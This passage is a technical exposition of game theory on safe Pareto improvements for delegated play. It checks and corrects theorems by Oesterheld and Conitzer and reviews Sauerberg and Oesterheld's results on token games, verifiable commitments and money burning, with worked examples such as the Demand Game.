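where the second argument of π₁ names the line onto which it projects, and the first player's payoff in the first argument fixes the position. Call this point E₁. The equation holds whatever the probabilities are, as long as the mean is **d**. Projecting onto a bent frontier would not have this property, which is why the theorem uses chords.

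In the same way, moving every outcome to the right gives a point E₃ on L₃. The points of L₂ are reachable because each of them can replace all the default outcomes at once. By convexity, the players can also reach the part of L₁ between E₁ and L₂, the part of L₃ between L₂ and E₃, and everything between these lines and **d**. (Oesterheld and Conitzer leave out the possibility that L₁ or L₃ is a single point, as an easy case. It arises when a player gets the same payoff in every default outcome.)

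This argument works only if no outcome has to move down to reach L₁. Oesterheld and Conitzer state that all outcomes lie below L₁, which is true in Case A. Since (M₁, M₂) is feasible, the right end of L₁ gives the second player at least M₂. The chord falls from left to right, so its other points do too, and no default outcome can lie above it.

For Case B, they appeal to "a similar argument", but the statement can be false in that case. Suppose that in the last game the outcome worth (1, 1) paid (2.5, 2.5) instead. C stays the same, and L₁ still runs from (0, 4) to (4, 0). But (2.5, 2.5) lies above L₁, and moving it vertically onto L₁ would give (2.5, 1.5), which lowers the second player's payoff by 1.

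Leaving such outcomes unchanged and moving only those below the chord fixes this. The first player's payoffs still don't change, and the plan's mean is directly above **d**, on L₁ or higher. If it is higher and **d** is below L₁, the players can mix the plan with the default to reach E₁ exactly. If **d** is above L₁, no improvement on it lies below the chord, so the theorem holds trivially and guarantees no improvement. This happens in the modified game if the probabilities stay the same, because the default mean is then (2.25, 2.25). Yet replacing (2.5, 2.5) with (3, 3) is safe and raises the mean to (2.5, 2.5).

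Case B needs one more reachable point, E₂, that lies on or above both chords. Oesterheld and Conitzer obtain E₂ by replacing each outcome with a point that is at least as good for both players and lies on whichever chord is higher. Outcomes above both chords have no such replacement, but again they can be left unchanged.

Another construction treats all outcomes alike. Move each one in a straight line towards (M₁, M₂) until it reaches the frontier. Neither player loses on the way, and neither gets more than Mᵢ. Between m₁ and M₁ the frontier is never below L₁, and between m₂ and M₂ it is never below L₃, so every replacement is on or above both chords. Their average E₂ is too, because the points above a straight line form a convex set, and so do the points above two lines. (Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the same conclusion by calling the upper edge of the two chords concave. It is in fact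 convex, and that is why the region above it is convex.)

The line from E₁ to E₂ then never falls below L₁, and the line from E₂ to E₃ never falls below L₃. An improvement on **d** that lies below both chords therefore lies inside the figure with corners **d**, E₁, E₂ and E₃, and every point of that figure is reachable.

In the unmodified game, E₁ = (1.5, 2.5) and E₃ = (2.5, 1.5). To get E₂, one moves (1, 1) towards (4, 4) until it reaches (3, 3), leaves (4, 0) and (0, 4) fixed because they are already on the frontier, and takes the average, which is (2.5, 2.5). The four points form a square of area 1, so the proof gives twice the area that the theorem guarantees. The theorem omits the extra area because E₂ depends on the probabilities, whereas E₁ and E₃ depend only on the mean and the range.

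### What the mean and the range cannot settle

Without more information about the default, no theorem could guarantee the second player more than E₁ in this game while keeping the first player's average at 1.5. A safe plan never lowers a player's payoff in any default outcome, so it can keep the first player's average unchanged only by keeping that player's payoff unchanged in every outcome. The second player's best average is therefore the average height of the frontier above the default outcomes.

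In this game, that average is 17/6 (about 2.83), the value given by the formula for R, while the theorem guarantees only 2.5. But suppose the (1, 1) outcome were worth (0, 0) instead, and the default produced it with probability 1/4 and each of (4, 0) and (0, 4) with probability 3/8. The mean would still be (1.5, 1.5), with the same range. The first player would now get only 0 or 4, where L₁ meets the frontier, so the second player's limit would be exactly 2.5. Players who know only the mean and the range cannot tell which of these two defaults they face.

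The same reasoning applies in Case A. If the frontier bends above L₁ and the default may give the first player a payoff near the bend, safe plans can reach points above the chord that the theorem does not cover.

Oesterheld and Conitzer restrict the theorem to two players to keep it simple. With two players, fixing one player's payoff leaves a single best payoff for the other, so a projection is a single point. With three, fixing one player's payoff can leave many frontier points, some better for the second player and others for the third, and the chords have no obvious counterpart. The formula for R holds with any number of players, but it requires the probabilities that the theorem avoids.

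## Pareto improvements that no safe plan can reach

In the example with the action c, the best safe plan that treated both players equally gave each 2.5 on average, although an order to play c would have given each a certain 3. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this game to prove that in some games, an outcome gives every player more than the default does on average, but no safe plan has expected payoffs equal to that outcome's payoffs (Proposition 16). This holds even if the players may invent tokens and assign utilities freely.

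### A certain payoff that beats the average

As a reminder, the game's payoffs are:

| What the players choose | Payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both choose a | −5 each |
| One chooses a, the other b | 4 for the player of a, 0 for the player of b |
| Both choose b | 1 each |
| Only one chooses c | −100 for that player, 10 for the other |
| Both choose c | 3 each |

Removing the dominated action c leaves a version of Chicken with three equilibria. In two of them neither player randomises, and the payoffs are (4, 0) and (0, 4). In the third, each player chooses a with probability 3/8.

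Suppose the default produces each of the one-sided outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), with probability p, where 0 < p ≤ 1/2, and produces (1, 1) or (−5, −5) with the remaining probability, 1 − 2p. Each player's mean payoff under the default is then at most 4p + (1 − 2p) = 1 + 2p, which is at most 2. So an order to play c gives each player at least 1 more on average.

No safe plan can have expected payoffs of (3, 3). These add up to 6, and every other point of C has a lower total, so a plan can average 6 only by yielding (3, 3) in every case. But whenever the default would have been (4, 0), the first player would then lose 1, so the plan would not be safe.

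The proposition also requires representatives who satisfy the elimination and isomorphism assumptions. The representatives who look up their actions in books can satisfy them, even at p = 1/2. Suppose one printer makes both books and tosses a coin to decide which of the two one-sided equilibria the page for this game recommends. Then Alice and Bob will never clash, and the original players, who don't know how the coin landed, give each equilibrium a probability of 1/2.

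### The price of safety

(4, 0) and (0, 4) are on the Pareto frontier, so a safe plan has to leave them as they are. The most it can do for both players is to turn everything else into (3, 3), which gives

p · (4, 0) + p · (0, 4) + (1 − 2p) · (3, 3) = (3 − 2p, 3 − 2p).

No safe plan gives both players more than 3 − 2p on average. Under a safe plan, the players' total is 4 whenever the default is one-sided and at most 6 otherwise, so it averages at most 8p + 6(1 − 2p) = 6 − 4p, or 3 − 2p each. Without the safety requirement, each player could get 3 for certain, which is 2p more.

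| Default | p | Default mean, each | Best equal safe payoff | Order to play c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both randomise as in the third equilibrium | 15/64 | 0.625 | about 2.53 | 3 |
| (1, 1) half the time, otherwise one-sided | 1/4 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Always one-sided | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In the first row, p is 3/8 · 5/8 = 15/64, and the safe plan secures about 80 per cent of what the players could gain by playing c. In the second row, it secures two thirds of that gain. In the last row, it secures none of it, because every default outcome is already on the frontier and the only safe payoff vector is the default's, (2, 2).

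Requiring safety thus rules out the most improvement when the representatives always settle on one of the two equilibria. This is awkward because people delegate in the hope that their representatives will coordinate well. A safe plan can improve on a default in which the representatives sometimes clash, but it can't improve on a lopsided default in which they always coordinate.

### A test for points on the frontier

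The argument about (3, 3) works for any point on the frontier. Choose nonnegative weights wᵢ for the players, not all 0, and let M be the highest value of the weighted sum Σ wᵢ · yᵢ in C. The points of C where the sum equals M form a face of C. With two players, a face is normally a corner or a straight edge, and every frontier point lies on at least one face.

A safe plan can reach a point **y** on a face F only if, for every default outcome, F contains a point that is at least as good for every player. The proof takes four steps:

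1. By the formula for the reachable set, **y** is the average of points **z**(a), one for each default outcome a, where **z**(a) is in C and is at least as good as a for everyone.
2. Since each **z**(a) is in C, its weighted sum is at most M.
3. The average of these weighted sums is M, because **y** is on F. If none of the numbers exceeds M and their average is M, they must all equal M.
4. Every **z**(a) is therefore on F, and it is at least as good as a.

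In the game above, no safe plan has a mean on the frontier as long as both one-sided outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), are possible. Equal weights give the face that consists of (3, 3) alone, which is worse for the first player than (4, 0). Weights of 3 and 1 give the edge from (3, 3) to (4, 0), but no point on this edge gives the second player the 4 that (0, 4) does. The edge from (0, 4) to (3, 3) fails in the same way for the first player. So do the steep outer edges, which lead to the cells worth −100 to one player. The plan that always yields (4, 0), (0, 4) or (3, 3) never produces an inefficient outcome, but its mean still lies below the frontier because it averages points from both sides of the bend at (3, 3).

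The players can reach a corner safely exactly when it passes the test, meaning that it is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome. In that case, they can order their representatives to go there. If an edge passes the test, safe plans can reach at least one point on it, but not necessarily every point.

The dispute over the sea passage described by Sauerberg and Oesterheld passes this test. The default can yield (5, 0), (0, 5), (2, 2) or, in a naval war, (−10, −10). The highest total payoff is 7, which is reached on the edge from (8, −1) to (−1, 8). This edge contains (5, 2), (2, 5) and (3.5, 3.5), which are at least as good for both countries as the first three outcomes, respectively, and all of which are better than war. If the countries can assign utilities to tokens, they can therefore secure a total of 7 without either risking a worse result than under the default.

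### Why convexity does not help

Because C is convex, a safe plan can replace (1, 1) with a lottery, but such a lottery averages only over what happens after one default outcome. The order to play c relies on averaging across default outcomes. It leaves the first player 1 worse off if the default would have been (4, 0) and 3 better off if it would have been (0, 4). The order is attractive because the possible gain makes up for the possible loss, but a safe plan cannot use a gain in one case to offset a loss in another.

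The order works like insurance. A player who would have won gives up 1, and a player who would have lost receives 3. Most people think fire insurance is worth buying, even though someone whose house never burns down would have been richer without it. The order is not safe, however, because a safe plan must not leave even the player who would have won worse off.

### Checking a claim about the Demand Game

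A short calculation shows that safe plans cannot always match every Pareto improvement in the Demand Game, even if only the military actions are available. Oesterheld and Conitzer say that in this case safe plans can match all of them, including the unsafe ones. They derive this claim from their theorem about two-player games, repeat it in the journal version, and present Proposition 16 as an exception to it.

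With only the military actions, C is the triangle with corners (−3, −3), (2, 0) and (0, 2). Suppose war has probability 1/2 and each one-sided annexation has probability 1/4. Each country's expected payoff is then −3/2 + 2/4 = −1, so (2, 0) is a Pareto improvement on (−1, −1). The next table shows a safe plan that gives Aliceland as much as any safe plan can.

| Default outcome | Probability | Best safe replacement for Aliceland |
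|---|---|---|
| −3, −3 | 1/2 | 2, 0 |
| 2, 0 | 1/4 | 2, 0 |
| 0, 2 | 1/4 | 0, 2 |
| **Mean:** −1, −1 | | 1.5, 0.5 |

Aliceland can get at most 1.5, because Bobbesia's annexation has to stay in place. The improvement (2, 0) is out of reach.

The claim also fails when war is rare. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, the probability of war is only 1/16 and each country's expected payoff is 0.75. Payoffs of (1.25, 0.75) are feasible and would be a Pareto improvement. But replacing war with (2, 0) raises Aliceland's expected payoff by only 5/16, to about 1.06, and no safe plan does better for Aliceland.

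The claim fails for every default in which war is possible but not certain. War is the only outcome that a safe plan can change, and every other point of C is better than war for both countries. If one country gains 5 by avoiding war, the other gains at least 3, so every safe plan that helps one country helps the other at least three fifths as much. But the unsafe improvements always include some that help only one country.

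The claim would hold if war had payoffs (k, k) instead of (−3, −3), with k between 0 and 1. Let w be the probability of war. Every other outcome has a total payoff of 2, so the default means add up to 2(1 − w) + 2kw, which is 2w(1 − k) below the highest feasible total. No Pareto improvement can add more than that to the total. If the countries replace war with (2 − k, k), Aliceland's mean rises by the full 2w(1 − k) and Bobbesia's stays the same. Replacing war with (k, 2 − k) gives the whole gain to Bobbesia instead. Since the reachable set is convex, the countries can also divide all or part of the gain however they like, so every Pareto improvement is safely reachable.

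The replacement (2 − k, k) is feasible only if k is at least 0, because no outcome gives Aliceland more than 2. But if k is above 0, each country prefers a clash to yielding, so demanding strictly dominates refraining and the game is no longer Chicken. At k = 0, demanding is weakly dominant. The claim therefore holds for all defaults only when neither country would rather yield than clash, and that preference is what makes the Demand Game difficult.

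Safe plans can reach a smaller share of the Pareto improvements when war is worse. If k is negative and the default means are at least 0, the reachable improvements make up 1/(1 − k) of the area of all improvements. This share is a half for k = −1 and a quarter for the original k = −3.

The countries can still always secure the highest total, 2, by replacing war with any point on the frontier. In the Demand Game, requiring safety restricts only how they can divide the gain, whereas in the game with the action c it also reduces the gain itself.

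### Whether to accept an unsafe improvement

Suppose both players of the game with the action c are certain that the default will be one-sided, and agree that each of them is equally likely to come out ahead. Each expects 2 from the default, 2 from the best safe plan and 3 from an order to play c. There seems to be little reason for them to turn down a 50% higher expected payoff to avoid the chance of losing 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not argue that they should, and they accept that players who can calculate the default's expected payoffs could commit to a mixture of outcomes with higher expected payoffs.

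DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, discusses an objection that Oesterheld has called a gap in the justification for SPIs. An SPI is better than the default however the representatives play, but it is not necessarily better than every other instruction the players could have given. For example, an order to play c is worse than the default in some cases but may be better on average than any SPI. Players who share a forecast need another reason to prefer the safe plan, such as a strong aversion to being the one who loses.

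The forecasts do not have to match exactly. If only the two one-sided outcomes are possible, a player who expects to win with probability q values the default at 4q, and will accept a certain 3 as long as q is at most 3/4. Two players who each put their own chances at 70 per cent cannot both be right, but both will sign. In the Demand Game, with the two annexations as the only possible defaults, a player values the default at 2q and the highest total is 2, so no fixed agreement can satisfy both countries if their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1. The extra total at (3, 3) means that insisting on safety gives up more, but it also leaves more room for disagreement about who would have won.

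Safe plans may still leave too little room for improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which two people have AI assistants agree on a time for a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0. Each person thinks the other will probably submit a program that insists on its owner's favourite slot but gives way to a program that never gives way. This is a reasonable guess, since such a program gets its owner's favourite slot when the other program yields and avoids a clash when it doesn't. The best response is a program that never gives way, so both people submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

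These two people assign probabilities and maximise their expected payoffs, but their probabilities conflict. If each thinks the other will give way with probability 0.8, and expects a payoff of 0 otherwise, each values the default at 2.4. No fixed payoff vector could give both of them that much. They could still agree to use slot 3 whenever their assistants would have chosen different slots, because this can't leave either of them worse off.

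Sauerberg and Oesterheld warn that players also have a reason to overstate their chances of winning. In the game with the action c, a player who privately expects to win half the time would settle for 2. By claiming a 0.9 probability of winning, this player can demand 3.6, which leaves the other at most 1.2. If both make the same claim, their demands total 7.2 when only 6 is available, so they fail to reach an agreement that would have suited both.

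A fixed agreement also requires the players to settle on a division, and they may disagree about what is fair. DiGiovanni sees it as an advantage of SPIs that they need no shared standard of fairness. In the main examples, each side makes the same demands as it would without the SPI, so the SPI doesn't make either side easier to exploit by lowering its demands or make a clash more likely by raising them.

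An unsafe agreement may not be an improvement even if both players sign it willingly. Suppose again that the default is always one-sided, but that both players are pessimists who put their own chance of winning at 20 per cent. Each values the default at 0.8, so each would accept an agreement to play b, worth (1, 1). The default payoffs always total 4, so the agreement is certain to lower the players' total payoff by 2. A safe plan cannot lower the total, because it never lowers either player's payoff.

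Adopting a safe plan before negotiating about an unsafe one protects the players if the talks fail, but it can also make the talks fail by improving each player's fallback. Suppose the true probabilities are 30 per cent for each one-sided outcome and 40 per cent for (1, 1), while each player expects to win 50 per cent of the time and lose only 10 per cent of the time. Each values the default at 4 · 0.5 + 1 · 0.4 = 2.4 and would accept a certain 3 instead. Once a safe plan has replaced (1, 1) with (3, 3), each values the fallback at 4 · 0.5 + 3 · 0.4 = 3.2 and refuses the 3. Under the true probabilities, each then gets an expected 2.4 instead of 3. Postponing the safe plan doesn't help if both players know that it will follow, because they will still compare the certain 3 with the safe plan.

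## When the players' real payoffs must keep the game's structure

The token plan for the Demand Game works only because Alice and Bob have instructions to avoid a clash that no longer does any harm. If the parliaments had to choose the tokens themselves, they would know that a clash was harmless and couldn't simply decide to fear it. The same problem arises if they have representatives but cannot verify each other's instructions.

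A token game with real payoffs does without assigned utilities. Each pair of tokens still triggers a correlated strategy of the original game, but whoever chooses the tokens cares about the payoffs they actually trigger. The isomorphism assumption then applies only if these payoffs themselves form a game isomorphic to the original, once the players have removed dominated actions. If player i's default payoff is v, the payoff from the matching token outcome must be

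Ψᵢ(v) = mᵢ · v + bᵢ, with mᵢ > 0,

and the same mᵢ and bᵢ must apply to every outcome. Mathematicians call such a map positive affine. It can shift, stretch or compress all of a player's payoffs together, but the players can no longer choose a replacement for each outcome separately. Oesterheld and Conitzer's versions of Chicken, in which every payoff v became 2v + 4, meet this condition.

### Why a milder war is not enough

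The condition may look too strict. Suppose the parliaments agree that a clash of tokens will lead to war nine times out of ten and to mutual restraint otherwise, and leave the other outcomes unchanged. A clash is now worth 0.9 · (−3) + 0.1 · 1 = −2.6 to each country. This makes a clash better for both countries, and the game is still Chicken because both rank the four outcomes as before.

But the countries may now play differently. In the equilibrium where both sides randomise, each must be indifferent between demanding and refraining, so −2.6q + 2(1 − q) = 1 − q, where q is the probability that the other side demands. This gives q = 1/3.6, or about 0.28, up from 0.25. Each country's expected payoff is 1 − q, which falls from 0.75 to about 0.72. The milder war leaves both countries worse off on average because they demand the desert more often. An isomorphic game avoids this problem by keeping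 every trade-off between the outcomes the same.

### Promises that others can check

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (AAAI 2026), Sauerberg and Oesterheld look for SPIs that rely only on commitments that can be verified after the event, meaning that the other players or an outsider can tell from watching the game whether somebody broke a promise. They could verify a promise to raise no army, for example, but not a promise to dread a meeting of two leaders. Sauerberg and Oesterheld regard verifiability as close to necessary for any outside enforcement, because courts and reputations can enforce a promise only if somebody can detect a breach. Verifiability also allows the original players to play the new game themselves.

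They study three settings, two of which come in two versions:

| Setting | What the players commit to | Finding an SPI |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Not to use certain actions | NP-complete |
| Token game with correlated strategies | To carry out the correlated strategy attached to each token outcome | Polynomial time |
| Token game with single outcomes | To play the one outcome attached to each token outcome | Polynomial time for any fixed number of players |
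| Default-conditional commitment by one player | To choose an action that depends on what that player would have done | NP-hard |
| Default-conditional commitment by all players | To carry out a strategy that depends on what all of them would have done | Polynomial time |

For disarmament and token games, the elimination and isomorphism assumptions can establish only two kinds of SPI. If the old and new games are isomorphic after elimination, the players can compare them outcome by outcome. Otherwise, the assumptions don't link play in the two games, so any surviving outcome of the new game might replace any surviving outcome of the old one. The new game is then an SPI only if it is a simple SPI, meaning that each of its outcomes is at least as good for everyone as every default outcome.

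### Giving up actions

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate disarmament with two people negotiating a contract, one of them a contract lawyer. Each makes a low, medium or high demand. The lawyer can also hide loopholes in the fine print, and the other party can insist on a simple contract, which limits the damage from loopholes but is less flexible. Adding loopholes strictly dominates leaving them out, so the other party insists on a simple contract.

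If the lawyer leaves out the loopholes and the contract is complicated, both parties get 1 more for every combination of demands. For example, two medium demands give payoffs of (5, 5) instead of (4, 4). The two games are isomorphic, with mᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 1, and nobody has to pretend to have different payoffs.

According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the lawyer can achieve this alone by promising not to use loopholes. But with the payoffs in their paper, the other party is then indifferent between simple and complicated contracts, so strict dominance does not eliminate the simple ones. The plan is an SPI if the other party also promises not to insist on a simple contract.

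In the Demand Game, disarmament alone cannot replace the leaders' plan, which fails without the pretended −3.

Even checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI can be difficult. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that it is as hard as the graph isomorphism problem, deciding whether two networks are identical apart from the names of their points. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem, but most computer scientists believe it is easier than NP-complete problems. Finding a suitable disarmament is NP-complete because the players have to search the original game for a smaller game with the right structure. If they may give up only a limited number of actions, there are few enough candidates to check them all, and the only difficulty left is checking each one.

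### A token game in which war still happens

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example of a token game with real payoffs is the dispute over the sea passage. By default, both countries claim only the disputed part, either by announcement or by sending the navy. Claims to the whole passage are strictly dominated, but they could yield (8, −1) or (−1, 8), which have the highest total in the game. The token game uses mᵢ = 0.6 and bᵢ = 2 for both countries:

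| Default outcome | Default payoffs | Token payoffs | How the countries produce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | (8, −1) and (−1, 8) with probability 0.4 each, (2, 2) with probability 0.2 |
| Only the first sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | (8, −1) with probability 2/3, (−1, 8) with probability 1/3 |
| Only the second sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | (−1, 8) with probability 2/3, (8, −1) with probability 1/3 |
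| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | (2, 2) or war, with probability 1/2 each |

The draws have to be verifiable, so the countries cannot use the private recommendations of a correlated equilibrium. An observer could not tell whether a player had followed a recommendation that only that player heard.

The new game is safe, but a clash of tokens still leads to war half the time. With assigned utilities, the countries could have replaced war with (3.5, 3.5). With real payoffs, neither country can get more than −4 after a clash, whatever token game they choose. To see this for the second country, consider the default outcome (5, 0). The first country must keep at least 5 and the total cannot exceed 7, so the second country's payoff can rise from 0 to at most 2. Hence b₂ ≤ 2. When the second country would have received 5, it must also keep at least 5, so 5m₂ + b₂ ≥ 5, or m₂ ≥ 1 − b₂/5.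 After a clash, it therefore gets

−10m₂ + b₂ ≤ −10 + 3b₂ ≤ −4.

The same holds for the first country. Every outcome without a war has a total payoff of at least 0, so the countries can produce (−4, −4) only if they sometimes fight.

When the draw prescribes war, both countries would rather call it off, and verification does not prevent this. An observer would notice the breach, but neither country would have a reason to complain to a court. If both countries expect to settle for (2, 2) instead, choosing the navy token is never worse than choosing the other one and is sometimes better, so the token game no longer has the structure of the original. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that the players do what the draw prescribes.

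### Which games allow it

Let V be the set of payoff vectors in the reduced game, and let V* contain those that lie on the Pareto frontier of the feasible set C. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Theorem 4.3 states exactly when a two-player game has an SPI by isomorphism, if the tokens trigger correlated strategies and V contains at least two vectors:

- If V* is empty, there is such an SPI.
- If V* contains exactly one vector, the answer depends on where it lies in each player's range of payoffs in V:
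  - If it is the highest or lowest payoff for both players, there is an SPI.
  - If it is an extreme payoff for only one player, it must be that player's highest. There is an SPI exactly when, for every vector in V that gives this player less, C also contains a vector that gives this player slightly more and the other player the same.
  - If it lies strictly between the highest and lowest payoffs for both players, there is no SPI.
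- If V* contains two or more vectors, there is no SPI.

The proof that two frontier vectors rule out an SPI takes four steps.

1. A payoff vector on the Pareto frontier cannot move. A safe plan must not lower anyone's payoff, and on the frontier it cannot raise one player's payoff without lowering the other's. So each player's payoff there is a fixed point, a value that the map Ψᵢ leaves unchanged.
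2. With two players, two different frontier vectors differ in both payoffs. If they gave one player the same payoff, the vector that gave the other player more would be a Pareto improvement on its rival, which would then not be on the frontier.
3. Each player's map therefore has two different fixed points, v and w. Subtracting mw + b = w from mv + b = v gives m(v − w) = v − w, so m = 1 and b = 0.
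4. Both maps are the identity, which leaves every payoff unchanged, including those of outcomes far below the frontier.

A single fixed point can be enough to block all changes. If Ψᵢ leaves v* unchanged, then

Ψᵢ(v) − v = (mᵢ − 1)(v − v*).

Unless mᵢ = 1, this has opposite signs above and below v*. If the player has default payoffs on both sides of v*, any mᵢ other than 1 would therefore lower at least one of them. But if v* is the player's highest payoff, the players can raise all the lower payoffs by compressing them towards v*.

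When no default outcome is on the frontier, as in the sea passage dispute, an SPI always exists. Let **r** be the vector that gives each player the highest payoff they get anywhere in C. It may not be feasible, but the players can move every default vector **v** a small fraction ε of the way towards it:

Ψ(**v**) = (1 − ε)**v** + ε**r**.

This is a positive affine map, and it lowers nobody's payoff. We still need to show that the first part of each line from **v** to **r** lies inside C. Since **v** is not on the frontier, some point **p** in C is a Pareto improvement on it. If **p** is not on the line, C also has a point on the other side, where one player gets their highest payoff. C is convex, so it contains the segment between these two points, and this segment crosses the line beyond **v**. There are finitely many default vectors, so some ε is small enough for all of them.

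### No real-payoff plan for the Demand Game

In the Demand Game, both (2, 0) and (0, 2) are on the frontier. The first fixes Aliceland's payoff of 2 and the second fixes its payoff of 0, so 2m + b = 2 and b = 0. This gives m = 1, so war must still be worth −3 to Aliceland, and the same holds for Bobbesia. There is no simple SPI either, since the countries cannot both get 2. The parliaments could replace war with mutual restraint using assigned utilities, but they can't make any safe improvement with real payoffs.

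In the game with the action c, (1, 1) also has to stay where it is, because the two one-sided outcomes, (4, 0) and (0, 4), are on the frontier. The plan that replaced (1, 1) with (3, 3) depended on assigned utilities.

Efficient compromises can be just as restrictive as lopsided outcomes. Suppose the version of Chicken that pays (6, 6), (7, 2), (2, 7) or (0, 0) also has dominated actions that could produce (8, 3) and (3, 8). Both players could gain 1 in each lopsided outcome, and (6, 6) is the only default outcome left on the frontier. But 6 lies between each player's lowest payoff of 0 and highest payoff of 7, so no payoff can change.

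With three players, two frontier vectors are no longer enough to rule out an SPI, because they may give one player the same payoff. Suppose an arms dealer earns 5 if at least one country demands the desert and 0 if both refrain. The frontier outcomes (2, 0, 5) and (0, 2, 5) fix all the countries' payoffs but only one of the dealer's. The players could replace mutual restraint, worth (1, 1, 0), with a coin toss between the two annexations nine times out of ten. This gives (1, 1, 4.5) on average. The dealer's payoffs change from 0 and 5 to 4.5 and 5, which is a positive affine change, so the plan is an SPI, though only the dealer gains from it.

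### Finding a plan, and how often there is one

A linear program can find these SPIs for any number of players. Its variables are each player's mᵢ and bᵢ and the probabilities of the correlated strategies that produce the new payoffs. It maximises the total gain over all default payoff vectors. Unlike the program for assigned utilities, it does not split into a separate problem for each default outcome, because all outcomes share the same mᵢ and bᵢ.

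Linear programs cannot require a number to be strictly positive, so the solution may set some mᵢ to 0, which would make all of that player's payoffs equal. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this by mixing the solution with a small share of the default. Every mᵢ is then positive, and the mixture still improves on the default if the original solution did.

If each token outcome must trigger a single outcome of the original game, the players know exactly what they will get rather than just the expected value, but they have fewer payoffs to choose from. Each player's map is a straight line, so two points determine it. With n players, the algorithm selects at most n + 1 default payoff vectors that together fix every player's map. It tries every replacement for these vectors and checks whether the resulting map sends the remaining vectors to outcomes that exist. A two-player game with 16 outcomes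 has at most 16³ = 4,096 combinations to try. The number grows exponentially with the number of players, and the problem becomes NP-complete if the input lists only the nonzero payoffs.

In their later paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld estimated how often such plans exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. They drew every payoff independently from a uniform distribution and removed strictly dominated actions. Token games with real payoffs and correlated strategies gave an SPI in 9.0 per cent of the games, and a simple SPI existed in 7.5 per cent. Plans like the leaders' plan, which assign the representatives utilities and restrict them to some of the game's own actions, worked in 6.4 per cent.

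Every game with a simple SPI also has a token-game SPI, because the players can move all default payoffs most of the way towards the simple SPI's payoff vector. Token games with real payoffs therefore helped in only about 1.5 per cent of the games where agreeing on one fixed correlated strategy was not already safe. Real disputes do not have independent random payoffs, so these percentages are more useful for comparing the methods than for predicting how often they will work.

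### Acting on a revealed default

Default-conditional commitment, in which players credibly reveal what they would have done and act on it, avoids the affine restriction. If every player can do this, nobody has to choose under the new payoffs, and the players can achieve everything that assigned utilities make possible, including replacing war with mutual restraint in the Demand Game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also cover players who may use only single outcomes as replacements. These players have an SPI exactly when some outcome in the payoff table is a strict Pareto improvement on an outcome of the reduced game.

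Sometimes only one player can reveal a default. In the Complicated Temptation Game, player 1 can promise to play R1 if the default would have been T1, and R2 if it would have been T2. Player 1 no longer needs to adjust the robot's payoffs, because the default determines which project the robot works on. Player 2 still has to respond, so player 2's payoffs must keep their structure, and they do because each rises by exactly 1. Player 1's payoffs need not be isomorphic, and here they are not, because two default outcomes worth 1 to player 1 become worth 3 and 2, and no single affine map can send 1 to both.

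Such a plan can fail if player 2 is indifferent between two actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct a game in which two of player 2's default replies always give player 2 the same payoff, but against one of player 1's actions they give player 1 either 1 or 3. Under the commitment, the corresponding replies give player 1 either 2 or 4. If player 2 sticks to the matching reply, player 1 gains 1. But swapping the replies would fit player 2's payoffs equally well, and player 1's payoff could then fall from 3 to 2. The plan is safe only if every way of matching player 2's replies is an improvement. This makes it hard even to check a proposed plan, and Sauerberg and Oesterheld leave open whether the problem is in NP.

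A default has to be chosen independently of the agreement as well as revealed honestly. DiGiovanni and colleagues study a setting where each player submits a computer program containing a default program that the other player can read. The submitted programs work out which actions the defaults would have produced and replace an inefficient result with a Pareto improvement. Neither side can misreport its default, but a player who expects the programs to replace war with mutual restraint may write a default that always demands the desert. If both players do so, the result is always (1, 1), and a country that would have annexed the desert unopposed without the agreement is worse off by 1.

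## Burning money, side payments and outside bettors

In a token game with real payoffs, each player's new payoffs must be a positive affine transformation of their default payoffs, and every new payoff vector must lie in C. The players need the first condition because it is their reason to expect the same play in both games. The second depends on what they can do besides playing the original game. In their November 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld study three ways for players to attach vectors outside C to their tokens: destroying utility, paying each other, and selling a security to an outsider.

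### Burning money

Money burning means that players commit to destroy some of their own utility after certain token outcomes. They can then produce any payoff vector that some point of C matches or exceeds for every player:

{ **y** : some **z** in C has zᵢ ≥ yᵢ for every player i }.

With two players, burning money adds everything below and to the left of C and doesn't change the Pareto frontier. Destroying utility can still help, because sometimes the only way to raise player 1's payoff after some token outcome also raises player 2's, while the affine map requires player 2's payoff to stay the same. Player 2 can then burn the excess.

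This happens in the Hawk-Dove-Crazy game. The reduced game works roughly like Rock-Paper-Scissors with uneven payoffs, where Hawk beats Dove, Dove beats Crazy, and Crazy beats Hawk. In the full game, player 1 can also play Superdove, and player 2 can also play Refrain. Superdove yields (5, 5) if player 2 plays Refrain and (−2, 12) otherwise. Refrain is strictly dominated, and once it is eliminated, Superdove is eliminated too, so competent players never reach (5, 5) by themselves.

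The token game moves each of player 1's payoffs halfway towards 6, the highest, so that v becomes 0.5v + 3. Player 2's payoffs don't change. Three of the default payoff vectors show how this works:

| Default payoffs | Token payoffs | How the players produce them |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 2 | 6, 2 | Hawk against Dove, as before |
| 2, 6 | 4, 6 | Superdove, against Refrain with probability 6/7 and Hawk with probability 1/7 |
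| 4, 0 | 5, 0 | Superdove against Refrain, after which player 2 burns 5 |

Without burning, no token game with real payoffs improves on the default. The vector (6, 2) is on the frontier, so it cannot change. Since 2 lies between player 2's lowest and highest payoffs, none of player 2's payoffs can change either. A plan must therefore raise all of player 1's other payoffs without changing player 2's, but every point of C that gives player 1 more than 4 also gives player 2 more than 0.

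Even with burning, player 1 cannot gain more than in the table. The vector (4, 6) lies on the edge of the frontier between (−2, 12) and (5, 5), so a default payoff of 2 can become at most 4. Because 6 has to remain 6, these two values determine the best possible map for player 1.

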